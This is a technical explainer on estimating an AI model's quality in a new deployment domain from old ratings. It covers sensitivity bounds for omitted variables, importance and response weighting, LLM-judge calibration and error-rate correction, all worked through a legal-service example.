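The evaluator can calculate σ and ν from source labels and unlabelled target data, but has to assume the other three terms, which are called *sensitivity parameters*. If any of these three is zero, there is no bias. A variable therefore causes bias only if it affects the labels and is more common in one domain than the other. (Lin and colleagues write ρ as a squared correlation. The definition here follows Chernozhukov and colleagues, under which the product of the five terms equals the bias exactly.)

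In the legal service, σν is 0.79. Suppose omitted variables explain 10% of the remaining label variation and would increase ν² by 10%. Then C_Y and C_D are both 0.32, and the bias is at most 0.08 even with a perfect correlation, so the value lies between 0.64 and 0.80 before allowing for sampling error.

A plausible omitted variable can break those assumptions. Suppose one in ten general raters already applies a lawyer's standard to every kind of request, and nobody recorded which ones. On multi-step advice, these strict raters accept 42% of answers and the others accept 62%, so the average is the observed 60%. The two groups agree on other requests. If every verdict in the legal service follows the strict standard, the value there is 0.63, and the estimate of 0.72 is 0.09 too high.

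The type of rater explains less than 0.2% of the remaining label variation in general chat, because multi-step requests and strict raters are both rare there. But including it would multiply ν² by ten, which makes C_D equal to 3. A variable that explains little of the label variation in the source can therefore cause a large bias in the target. If the records had identified the strict raters, the evaluator could have used their ratings alone, though only about five of the 50 ratings of multi-step advice would have come from them. If no source rater had applied the strict standard, C_D would be infinite and the formula would give no limit.

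A related approach, the *marginal sensitivity model*, sets a worst-case limit on the factor by which omitted variables can change the odds that any individual case, given its observed features, comes from the target. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that this is stricter than necessary, since the bias depends only on averages. A limit of 2 guarantees that C_D² is at most 0.5, but C_D can be small even when no such limit holds.

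### A test on altered mathematics problems

Lin and colleagues tested their bound by estimating how well GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, solves altered versions of competition mathematics problems. The labelled source was MATH, a standard set of such problems, and the targets were the two variants of MATH-Perturb. MATH-P-Simple changes surface details such as the numbers, and MATH-P-Hard changes the underlying logic. The researchers knew the true results on both variants, so they could check each estimate.

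The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic on both variants, and more so on MATH-P-Hard. To measure the strength of the omitted variables, the researchers increased the product ρC_YC_D until the worst-case estimate reached the true result. The product had to be larger for MATH-P-Hard than for MATH-P-Simple with all six representations of the problems they tried, which ranged from counts of word categories to GPT-4.1's own representation.

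Most of the weaker representations also overstated the overlap between domains. On MATH-P-Hard, their estimates of ν² were about 1.2, close to the value of 1 for identical domains, even though the problems required different reasoning. (In the legal example, ν² is 5.4.) With GPT-4.1's own representation, ν² was much larger and the omitted variables appeared weakest. For Empath, a word-category dictionary, the estimate was a large negative number, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that overlap had failed severely. Two domains may therefore look alike because the representation is poor, and switching to a better one may reduce the apparent overlap.

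The test doesn't show that an evaluator could have predicted the true results. The researchers chose the sensitivity parameters after seeing those results, and a large enough product of these parameters can account for any error. The test also used mathematics problems, which, unlike most preference ratings, have definite answers.

Memorisation may explain part of the optimism. Lin and colleagues expected that GPT-4.1's training data included MATH but not MATH-Perturb. We can't tell from a problem's text whether it was in the training data, so this is an omitted variable. If all the source problems were in the training data and none of the altered ones were, overlap fails on that variable and no reweighting of the old results can correct for it. The same could happen with old rated conversations if developers later used them to tune the assistant.

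### Choosing the sensitivity parameters

Since the data do not determine ρ, C_Y and C_D, researchers usually use *benchmarking*, which compares the omitted variables with a measured one. They leave the measured variable out, calculate how much the estimate and the weights change, and ask whether anything still missing could change them as much. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) formalizes this method for a closely related task, generalizing an experimental result to a different population.

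The legal service can use the kind of request as a benchmark for how much an unmeasured variable could matter. Without the kind of request, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the raw source average of 0.86, which is 0.14 above the adjusted figure. The kind of request explains only about 4.5% of the label variation in general chat (C_Y = 0.21), but it raises the average squared weight from 1 to 5.4 (C_D = 2.1), and the correlation ρ has magnitude 0.91. If an unmeasured variable had the same three values, the bias could reach 0.32 and the true value could be from 0.40 to 1. If the product of the three were a quarter as large, the range would be 0.64 to 0.80. The width of the range depends almost entirely on how strong the evaluator thinks an unmeasured variable could be compared with the kind of request.

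Lin and colleagues benchmark by comparing a simple representation with a richer one. They also suggest removing features from the best available representation and measuring the effect. Both procedures estimate how much a representation of the text may lose, but give little information about facts outside the text, such as the raters' standards.

The right values also vary between tasks. Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models in two experiments, and the models performed best in the target domain with ρC_YC_D at about 0.8 for ratings of emotion and about 0.06 for hate speech. With the legal service's σ and ν, the first value would allow a bias of 0.63 and the second a bias of 0.05. The experiments tested training, not evaluation, so these figures only illustrate how far off the bound could be with a value borrowed from another task.

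*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) and *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) both caution that benchmarking cannot rule out omitted variables. The latter adds that benchmarking is most useful to researchers who already have strong knowledge of which variables matter in their subject. For the legal service, that knowledge would have to come from lawyers who can say what general raters tend to overlook.

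Some researchers report how strong the omitted variables would have to be to overturn a conclusion, rather than choosing the parameters. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) calls one such measure the *robustness value*. If the legal service needs at least 65% of answers to be acceptable, the robustness value is about 8.5%, leaving sampling error aside. Omitted variables that explain less than 8.5% of the remaining variation in the labels, and less than 8.5% of the variation in the full weights, cannot lower the estimate from 0.72 to 0.65. Someone still has to decide whether stronger variables are plausible. The unrecorded strict raters explain under 0.2% of the label variation but 90% of the variation in the weights, so the robustness value cannot rule out that they would lower the estimate that far.

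Wang and colleagues' example shows that benchmarking can make a result look more robust than it is. They re-examined a study that compared teenage employment in 584 US counties whose states raised the minimum wage in 2007 with that in 1,377 counties whose states did not. After adjustment for measured differences between the counties, the increase appeared to reduce employment by 3.7%. Omitted variables as strong as any of the measured ones could not have explained this away. But the adjusted figures also showed the two groups diverging by 3.8% in 2006, before the increase, and omitted variables of that strength could not have produced that gap either.

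## Importance weighting and the variance of the weights

If lawyers judge answers as general raters do, and general chat contains every kind of client question, weighting the old labels gives the right value on average. A single estimate can be far off, though, because it may depend mostly on a few heavily weighted conversations. The loss of precision is tolerable when only the mix of prompts changes, as in the legal service, but if the model changes too, weighting whole responses can make a thousand ratings no more informative than two or three.

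### The weighted estimate

Take n rated conversations from the source domain, where conversation i has prompt xᵢ, response aᵢ, label yᵢ and importance weight wᵢ. The plain weighted estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i.$$

The expected value of each term is the weighted sum from the previous section, which equals V(π). The estimate is therefore unbiased for any n, provided the weights are correct.

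In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) apply the same argument to cross-validation, which tests a predictor on labelled examples held out from its training. In one simulation, they fitted a curve to 150 points centred on 1 and needed it to be accurate for target points centred on 2. When they chose between versions of the curve by weighted cross-validation, the average error on the target points was 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 when they chose using the target labels.

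A common variant, the *self-normalised* estimate, divides by the total weight instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{SN} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights average 1 in theory, but their average in a particular sample can differ. Suppose the 1,000 general-chat conversations happen to include 60 requests for multi-step advice and 690 short questions, instead of the expected 50 and 700. With weights of 0.29 on short questions, 1.2 on drafting and 10 on multi-step advice, the total weight is 1,097. If the success rates are exactly as expected, the plain estimate is 0.78 and the self-normalised estimate is 0.71, which is closer to the true 0.72. If every answer were acceptable, the plain estimate would be 1.10, which is impossible for a success rate, while the self-normalised estimate would be 1.

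Over repeated samples of 1,000 ratings, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.053 for the plain estimate and 0.037 for the self-normalised one. A thousand labels from the legal service itself would give 0.014. Self-normalisation introduces a small bias because the total weight is random, but Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, note that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the legal example, the bias is about 0.0006.

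### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* summarises how much precision the weights cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. In the legal example, the average squared weight (ν² in the bound on omitted-variable bias) is 5.4, so the 1,000 ratings are worth about 1,000/5.4, or 185. This is an approximation because it ignores the labels. With 185 unweighted labels from the legal service, the standard error would be 0.033, slightly less than the actual 0.037, because the verdicts with the largest weights, those on multi-step advice, also vary more than the rest.

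Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that the average squared weight equals the exponential of the second-order Rényi divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The effective sample size therefore falls as the domains grow further apart, and collecting more data of the same kind raises it only in proportion to the number of samples.

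Collecting different data can require far fewer ratings. The 50 conversations about multi-step advice account for 92% of the sum of squared weights. If the evaluator calculates a success rate for each kind of request and combines the rates using the target shares, 50 more ratings of multi-step advice reduce the standard error from 0.036 to 0.026, whereas 10,000 more ratings of short questions leave it at 0.036.

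### Obtaining the prompt weights

If the evaluator can sort prompts into categories and knows how common each category is in both domains, a prompt's weight is its category's share in the new domain divided by that category's share in the original one. Multi-step advice makes up 50% of client questions and 5% of general chat, so its weight is 10. The shares are estimates, but with 500 client questions on file, errors in them would add almost nothing to the standard error of 0.037.

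When no obvious categories exist, evaluators can train a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts. Suppose it sees n_S source prompts and n_T target prompts, and let η(x) be the probability it gives that prompt x came from the target. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{n_S}{n_T} \times \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}.$$

For example, suppose a classifier is trained on the 1,000 general-chat prompts and 500 client questions, which include 300 requests for multi-step advice, 250 of them from clients. If the kind of request is its only input, it gives each of these 300 requests a probability of 250/300, or 0.83, of coming from a client. The odds are 5 to 1, and multiplying them by 1,000/500 gives the same weight of 10. A small error in a high probability changes the weight a lot, so if the classifier gave 0.91 instead of 0.83, the weight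 would double.

An early justification for using this ratio comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). When a predictor's form is only approximately right, the ratio of target to source density is the best weight for fitting it in large samples. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that the same weights can make the fit unstable in small samples.

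### Classifiers that separate the domains too well

A classifier that can always tell the domains apart is useless for weighting, because it gives every source prompt a probability near 0 of coming from the deployment domain, and hence a weight near 0. Self-normalisation rescales these weights to sum to 1, so the estimate depends on whichever source prompts happened to get the highest probabilities.

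This can happen even when the true weights are moderate. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves of equal width, centred on m and −m. The logarithm of the true ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. But if the two samples do not overlap, a logistic classifier can always improve its fit by making the line steeper, so the estimated slope grows without limit. In practice, the weights then depend on when training stopped or on how strongly the software penalises large coefficients.

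When the two domains differ greatly, more data may not improve the estimated weights much. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers usually estimate the density ratio well when the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, here the average natural logarithm of the weight over target data, is below about 20. A divergence of 20 corresponds to weights of around 500 million. Above 20, the estimates were often severely wrong, and in one experiment the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

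A classifier may also pick up differences that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose 90% of client questions and 10% of general-chat prompts open with a formal greeting, which has no effect on whether an answer is acceptable. A classifier that uses the greeting multiplies the weight by 9 for prompts with a greeting and divides it by 9 for the rest. The estimate is still 0.72 on average, but the effective sample size falls from 185 to 23. A classifier that reads the full text can find dozens of similar cues, such as a footer from the web form or a local place name.

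The evaluator can avoid this by giving the classifier only features that could plausibly affect the labels. Leest and colleagues mention methods that calculate weights from slices of the data relevant to the model's errors, rather than from all features. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* first maps the inputs into a feature space where the two samples overlap more. Both approaches can lose information that matters, which brings back the omitted-variable bias of the previous section. For example, leaving out formal greetings would cause this bias if they identify the clients with serious disputes.

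A simple way to check the weights is to compare the weighted source with the target. Conversations about multi-step advice should carry half of the total weight, and the weighted average prompt length should match that of the client questions. A mismatch shows that the weights are wrong, but they can still be wrong when a few features match.

### Reweighting benchmarks and preferences

The same method can convert old benchmark results into a forecast for different prompts. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an existing one. It fits a generative model to each benchmark's prompts and uses the two models to calculate a weight for every old question. An evaluator could replace the new benchmark with a file of user prompts, as Huang and Hait do more simply with category shares. But benchmarks usually grade answers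 against a key, while users judge whether a reply helped them. The reweighted score therefore estimates how often the model would match the key on questions resembling the user prompts, which may differ from how often it would satisfy users.

Human preference data fits the purpose better. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, assume that each model has a quality score that depends on the prompt, and that the difference between two models' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. They represent prompts as embeddings (lists of numbers that capture meaning) and use importance weights to carry a comparison from one mix of prompts to another. In their example, the preferences are about sport in general, and the users ask mostly about particular sports. The procedure is *cross-fitted*, meaning that it fits its statistical models on one part of the data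 and applies them to another, which prevents those models from adapting to the noise in the labels they are correcting.

### Weights on whole responses

If an older model, rather than the assistant itself, wrote the rated answers, each label also needs a response weight. Like the probability of a response, this weight is a product over tokens:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})},$$

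where a_t is the token at position t and a_{<t} is the text before it.

Suppose two similar models typically differ by about 14% on the probability of a token, with the logarithm of each token's ratio varying independently and following a normal distribution with variance 0.02. In a 300-token answer, the variances add up to 300 × 0.02 = 6. The average weight must be 1, so the average logarithm of the weight must be −3. The average squared weight is then e⁶, or about 400. The effective sample size is therefore e⁻⁶ of the actual one, or roughly 0.25%, which is two or three answers for every thousand rated.

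The typical answer in this calculation has a weight of e⁻³, or 0.05. Half of the expected total weight comes from the 0.7% of answers with weights above 20. Most samples contain too few of the largest weights, so the plain estimate is usually too low and occasionally much too high. Cortes and colleagues note that when the mismatch is severe, nearly every sample gives tiny estimates for both an event and its opposite. An evaluator could estimate that 3% of answers are acceptable and 2% are unacceptable. Self-normalisation makes the two figures add up to 100%, but the split may then depend on a single answer.

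Real tokens are not independent. The variance grows faster than in this calculation if a model that differs from its predecessor on one token tends to differ in the same direction on later ones, and more slowly if the models agree on nearly every token. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on responses from a slightly outdated model, describes the same build-up of small differences and uses the effective sample size to detect it.

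The variance of the weights also depends on which of the two models gives more varied answers. For normal distributions with the same mean, Cortes and colleagues show that the average squared weight is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In one of their experiments, the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, and a classifier trained with importance weights still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples. With a ratio of 0.75, it learned quickly. Preference tuning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so logs from a heavily tuned model may be a poor basis for evaluating a less tuned one, even if the reverse works tolerably.

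Response weights also apply to pairwise comparisons. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of the reference model, which wrote both answers in every rated pair. The weighted estimate is half the average response weight of the winning answers. If the two models are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is correctly 0.5. If the reference model is unknown, they estimate it by training a model to imitate the logged answers, which adds another source of error.

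### How many ratings are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Let L be the KL divergence, the average of log w over data from the target. If the sample size is n = e^{L+t} for some t ≥ 0 and the labels lie between 0 and 1, the average absolute error of the plain estimate is at most

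$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_{\text{target}}\!\left(\log w > L + \tfrac{t}{2}\right)}.$$

The error is therefore small when n is well above e^L and log w stays fairly close to its average. Conversely, if n is well below e^L, the plain estimate will probably be wrong even when every label is 1.

A response typical of the new model has a weight of about e^L, which means the old model writes it about e^L times less often than the new model does. The evaluator therefore needs about e^L responses from the old model to expect even one like it. Self-normalising the weights doesn't change the required sample size.

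In the 300-token calculation, L is 3 and e^L is about 20, far below the 400 ratings that the effective sample size implies for each useful label. The figures differ because the effective sample size uses squared weights, so rare, enormous weights dominate it, while the KL divergence averages logarithms, which dampens them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^L can never exceed the average squared weight and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. For short answers, e^L is also only a rough threshold, because log w varies by about 2.4 in either direction, a factor of 12 in the weight. The gap grows as answers get longer, but even e^L soon becomes unattainable. For a 3,000-token answer, L is 30 and e^L is about ten trillion. Even two standard deviations below that, the required number is still around two million.

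An evaluator can't safely judge from the sample alone whether it is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis used weights to estimate a quantity they knew to be exactly 1, with samples of up to a million. The standard error calculated from the data stayed fairly small even where the actual error was large, because the sample did not contain the large weights that would have shown the error. The effective sample size has the same weakness. In a sample of 1,000 answers from the token calculation, it is usually several times the theoretical 2.5.

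As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, with 1% as a possible limit. In the legal example, the share is about 1%, since the largest weight is 10 and the total is about 1,000. They also give a counterexample in which the share looks small because the decisive case is too rare to have appeared yet.

### Rare violations

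A low rate of bad behaviour is harder to estimate than an average quality score, because an error of 0.005 matters little for a score of 0.72 but is as large as a violation rate of 0.005. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition for estimating such a rate with small relative error. Put simply, the weight of a typical violation must be small compared with the number of violations that n target-domain ratings would contain.

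Suppose 1 in 200 of the assistant's answers in the legal service breaks a rule, and all the violations occur in multi-step advice. A thousand ratings from the legal service would contain about 5 violations. But a violation in the source data has a weight of 10, so the condition fails, and 1,000 general-chat ratings would contain only 0.5 violations on average. There is a 61% chance that they contain none, in which case the estimated rate is zero. If they contain one, the plain estimate is 1%, twice the true rate.

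Old data with many violations, such as conversations in which testers tried to provoke them, can therefore be more useful than a representative sample. The evaluator then has to know how much more common each kind of provocation is in the tests than in real use.

### Conversations and sequences of actions

In a conversation, the response weight is the product of the ratios for all the model's replies. If users respond to a given text in the same way in both domains, the probabilities of their messages cancel, but every token the model wrote still contributes a ratio. Ten replies of 300 tokens each therefore contribute as many ratios as one reply of 3,000 tokens. In the token calculation, this makes the variance of the log weight 60 and the effective share of the data e⁻⁶⁰, about 10⁻²⁶.

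Sequences with far fewer decisions have the same problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) used the records of 500 patients to calculate weights for language models that choose sepsis treatments. They capped the ratio at each step at 20, and the cap affected 89% of the steps for an untuned language model. The effective sample size was still only about two, and one patient accounted for 63% of the total weight. The product of several capped ratios can still be very large.

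*Per-decision weights* help when each step has its own label. Let ρ_t be the ratio for reply t and r_t its label. Instead of multiplying the sum of all the labels by the weight of the whole conversation, the evaluator calculates

$$\sum_t \rho_0\,\rho_1 \cdots \rho_t\; r_t.$$

Later replies can't affect an earlier label, so their ratios average 1 and only add noise to its weight. Per-decision weights leave these ratios out without introducing bias. The label on the tenth reply still needs all ten ratios, though, and per-decision weights offer no gain if users give a single rating at the end. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses whole-sequence weights in one baseline and per-decision weights in another.

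### Trading variance for bias

Most other remedies make the weights more equal, which reduces the variance but adds bias. The table shows the results of several of them on the legal example, where the true value is 0.72. The total error is the root-mean-square error, which combines the bias and the standard error.

| Method, with 1,000 ratings | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
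| No weighting | 0.86 | 0.011 | 0.140 |
| Plain weights | 0.72 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.72 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Self-normalised, clipped at 8 | 0.73 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| Self-normalised, clipped at 5 | 0.76 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| Self-normalised, square roots of weights | 0.81 | 0.018 | 0.089 |
| Drafting and multi-step advice merged | 0.79 | 0.020 | 0.076 |

*Clipping* replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. A limit of 8 slightly reduces the total error, while a limit of 5 increases it. With only 100 ratings, a limit of 5 would lower the total error from about 0.12 to 0.09, because variance would matter more than bias. Without self-normalisation, clipping at 5 would give an estimate of 0.57, because the weight removed by clipping would count as unacceptable answers.

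In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until they clipped the largest 1% of weights, and then performance got worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation errors. The weight of 10 in the legal example is genuine, because multi-step advice is ten times as common among clients.

One rule, which Vehtari and colleagues attribute to Ionides, clips weights at √n times the average weight. For 1,000 ratings the limit is about 32 times the average, so clipping changes nothing in the legal example. In the 300-token calculation, the same rule raises the effective sample size from 2.5 to about 56, but it removes 29% of the expected total weight, nearly all of it from the responses most typical of the new model. A high effective sample size after clipping is therefore no evidence that the estimate is accurate.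 In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, stabilised weights had effective sample sizes above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked models no better than chance.

*Shrinkage* raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Sugiyama and colleagues describe this for training predictors, where λ = 0 ignores the weights and λ = 1 uses them in full. The square roots in the table correspond to λ = 0.5, which removes well under half of the original bias of 0.14. Cortes and colleagues instead sort the data by weight, divide it into groups and give each data point its group's average weight. Their classifier learned faster with these weights than with the original ones when they chose the number of groups by cross-validation.

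*Pareto smoothing*, the method of Vehtari and colleagues, adjusts only the largest weights. For 1,000 ratings, it fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves that describes the tails of many distributions, to the top 95 weights. It then replaces those weights with the values expected from the fitted curve, capped at the largest original weight. Because the smoothed weights still differ in size, the bias is usually smaller than with clipping.

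The fitted curve's shape parameter, k̂, also helps show when the estimate is unreliable, because it measures how heavy the tail is. Below 0.5, the variance of the weights is finite. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but the smoothed estimates are still useful in practice. Above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues advise against trusting the result. They also recommend checking the tail of the product of the weights and the quantity being averaged. The method needs weights that vary continuously, so it can't be used in the legal example, where the weights take only three values. Like the other diagnostics, k̂ depends on the weights in the sample, so it can't detect a kind of response that the old model never wrote.

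Merging categories also equalises the weights. If the legal service combined drafting with multi-step advice, the largest weight would fall from 10 to 2.7, but the estimate would rise to 0.79, because most of the rated conversations in the merged category are the easier drafting requests. Every biased method in the table errs towards the general-chat average of 0.86, so remedies that equalise the weights overestimate the model's performance when the new domain is harder than the old one.

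Describing responses more coarsely can make weighting feasible when weighting by token probabilities is not. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes each turn only by the tool the coach used and the style of its reply, and calculates weights for those choices. Capping the weights at 50 clipped at most 0.29% of them. This approach treats all replies with the same tool and style as interchangeable. The estimates apply to single turns, and the paper does not claim that they are unbiased for whole conversations.

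Xiang and colleagues use weights based on distance instead of probability ratios. They represent each prompt and response as an embedding and weight the rated responses so that the weighted set lies as close as possible to the new model's responses. In their simulation with 1,000 labels and a large shift, almost all the true ratios were close to zero, but the distance-based weights still produced a usable correction. These weights can be calculated without either model's probabilities, but they rely on people giving similar verdicts to texts with similar embeddings. For example, two legal answers that differ only in whether the deadline is 14 or 30 days may have nearly identical embeddings and opposite labels.

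## Predicting the missing labels with judges and reward models

Weighting whole responses fails for long answers, but the legal service can avoid it. It can run the assistant on its clients' questions, so that both the prompts and the answers come from the new domain, and then predict the verdicts people would give. The average prediction is the *direct estimate*. It usually has little random error, but any systematic error the predictor makes on legal answers carries over to the estimate.

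### The direct estimate step by step

The predictor is an *outcome model*, f(x, a), which turns a prompt and a response into an expected label. It usually consists of a judge and a correction that brings the judge's scores into line with human labels. There are four steps:

1. Run the assistant on the n target prompts to obtain its answers.
2. Score each answer with the judge.
3. Score the old, rated answers with the same judge and instructions, and fit a function from these scores to the human labels. This step is *calibration*.
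4. Apply the function to the new scores and average the results:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j, a_j).$$

For an assistant that uses tools or holds long conversations, step 1 also requires simulated tools or users.

Step 3 is essential when the judge is a reward model. Like the pairwise preferences it learns from, its scores have no fixed standard, so you can't tell from them alone what share of answers people would accept. Landesberg and Narayan calibrate in two stages. They first combine the judge's score with the length of the response, since judges often favour long answers. They then use *isotonic regression* to fit a curve that never falls and whose average on the labelled data equals the average human label. The curve is flat outside the range of the labelled scores, so they treat it as a warning sign if more than 5% of target scores fall there, which they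 can check without target labels.

Suppose the legal service's judge passes 92% of the assistant's short answers, 85% of its drafts and 80% of its multi-step advice, while people would accept 90%, 80% and 60%. Without calibration, the direct estimate is 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.84, compared with a true value of 0.72. With 500 client questions, the 95% interval runs from 0.81 to 0.87. This interval is less than half as wide as the one from reweighting the old labels (0.65 to 0.79), but it excludes the true value.

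In general chat, the judge passes 90% of answers and people accept 86%. Subtracting this average error of about 0.04 lowers the estimate only to 0.80, because general chat is mostly short questions, on which the judge makes little error. Calibrating separately for each kind of request gives 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.031. This is only slightly lower than the 0.037 from reweighting, because the correction for multi-step advice still depends on the same 50 rated conversations.

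An interval for a direct estimate has to include the uncertainty in the calibration. In Landesberg and Narayan's main benchmark, 95% intervals that treated the calibration as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time.

### What has to carry over

The error of a direct estimate has a simple form. Leaving sampling error aside, Landesberg and Narayan show that

$$V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[f(x,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\,y - f(x,a)\,].$$

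The *residual* is the label minus the prediction, y − f(x, a). The direct estimate is unbiased exactly when the average residual in the target domain is zero. For the uncalibrated judge, the average residual is 0.20 × (−0.02) + 0.30 × (−0.05) + 0.50 × (−0.20), or about −0.12.

The average prediction can be right even when individual predictions are wrong, as long as the errors cancel. A judge may therefore give the right average for the legal service and still overrate its multi-step advice. Source labels can be used to make the average error zero in the source domain, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be zero in the target domain. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this with 50 to 200 target labels for each model.

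The average residual is guaranteed to be zero if answers with the same score have the same average label in both domains and the source labels cover every score that occurs in the target. Using the same labelling rule in both domains is not enough. Suppose the judge passes every acceptable answer but also passes 20% of the unacceptable short answers, 25% of the unacceptable drafts and half of the unacceptable multi-step advice, which produces the pass rates above. People then accept 96% of the answers the judge passes in general chat but only 86% in the legal service. Neither people nor the judge have changed their standards, but more of the passed answers in the legal service are multi-step advice, where the judge misses a larger share of the unacceptable answers.

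Including the kind of request in the outcome model solves this problem in the example. In practice, the domains may differ in something nobody has recorded. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for any procedure without target labels, there is a possible target domain where its scores differ from the true acceptance rates by at least 0.25 on average.

### Two corrections for the judge's errors

Calibration starts from the judge's verdict and uses the share of such answers that people accept. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, let b be its pass rate in the target, c₁ the share of passed answers that people accept in the source and c₀ the corresponding share of failed answers. The calibrated estimate is

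$$\hat V_{\text{cal}} = b\,c_1 + (1-b)\,c_0.$$

In the legal example, b is 0.839 before rounding, c₁ is 0.959 and c₀ is 0, so the estimate is 0.839 × 0.959 = 0.80.

*Error-rate correction* starts from the true label instead. Let s₁ be the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and s₀ the share of unacceptable answers that it fails (its specificity). If the true value is V, the pass rate is

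$$b = V s_1 + (1-V)(1-s_0).$$

Solving for V gives the estimator that Lee and colleagues recommend, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat V_{\text{err}} = \frac{b + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}.$$

In general chat, the judge passes all the acceptable answers and fails 74% of the unacceptable ones. The estimate for the legal service is therefore (0.84 + 0.74 − 1)/0.74, or 0.78.

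| Correction, fitted on general chat | Estimate for the legal service |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Subtract the judge's average error | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.80 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.78 |
| Any of the three corrections, separately for each kind of request | 0.72 |

Calibration assumes that answers with a given judge verdict are acceptable equally often in both domains, while error-rate correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both. If the share of acceptable answers changes, these assumptions can't both hold for an informative but imperfect judge. With fixed error rates, a pass is stronger evidence of quality where more answers are good, just as a positive medical test is stronger evidence of disease where the disease is more common.

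Neither condition holds here when all requests are pooled. The judge passes 26% of the unacceptable answers in general chat and 43% of those in the legal service. Both conditions hold within each kind of request, but labels are then scarce. The source contains only about 20 unacceptable answers to requests for multi-step advice, so the judge's error rate on them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

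Both corrections fail if the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels. Error-rate correction requires dividing by s₁ + s₀ − 1, which is zero, and calibration returns the source average of 0.86 for every domain, with a narrow interval.

Another approach is to assume a range for the judge's error rates instead of a single value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small set of human labels to limit the error rates. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the method treated answers separately according to the judge's confidence. The method assumes that the human labels come from the same model and prompts as the rest of the data, so these gains don't apply directly to a new domain. A range is still useful there. For example, if the judge passes all acceptable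 legal answers and between 20% and 50% of unacceptable ones, a pass rate of 0.84 implies that between 68% and 80% of the answers are acceptable.

### Precision against robustness

Landesberg and Narayan compared the two corrections on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, separately from their main benchmark. The labels recorded which answer people preferred, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. When they introduced no deliberate shift, calibration had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for error-rate correction at its best pass mark. Calibration's 95% intervals were about nine times narrower (±0.015 against ±0.136), and both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

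They then changed the balance of labels in the calibration data while keeping the test data the same. In the test data, people preferred the first answer 51% of the time. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when that share was 30% in the calibration data, and 0.14 too high when it was 70%. The average bias of error-rate correction stayed below 0.007 throughout. With no shift, the typical errors in this second test were 0.009 for calibration and 0.032 for error-rate correction.

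The bias of calibration was about 70% of the difference in label balance. If that proportion holds for small differences and the random errors stay the same, the two methods have equal total error when the balance differs by about 4 percentage points, and the extra precision is no longer worthwhile beyond that. In the legal example, the balance differs by 14 points. The break-even point would be different for another judge or sample size.

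Like the simulations by Lee and colleagues, this experiment favoured error-rate correction, because it changed the balance of labels but not the judge's error rates.

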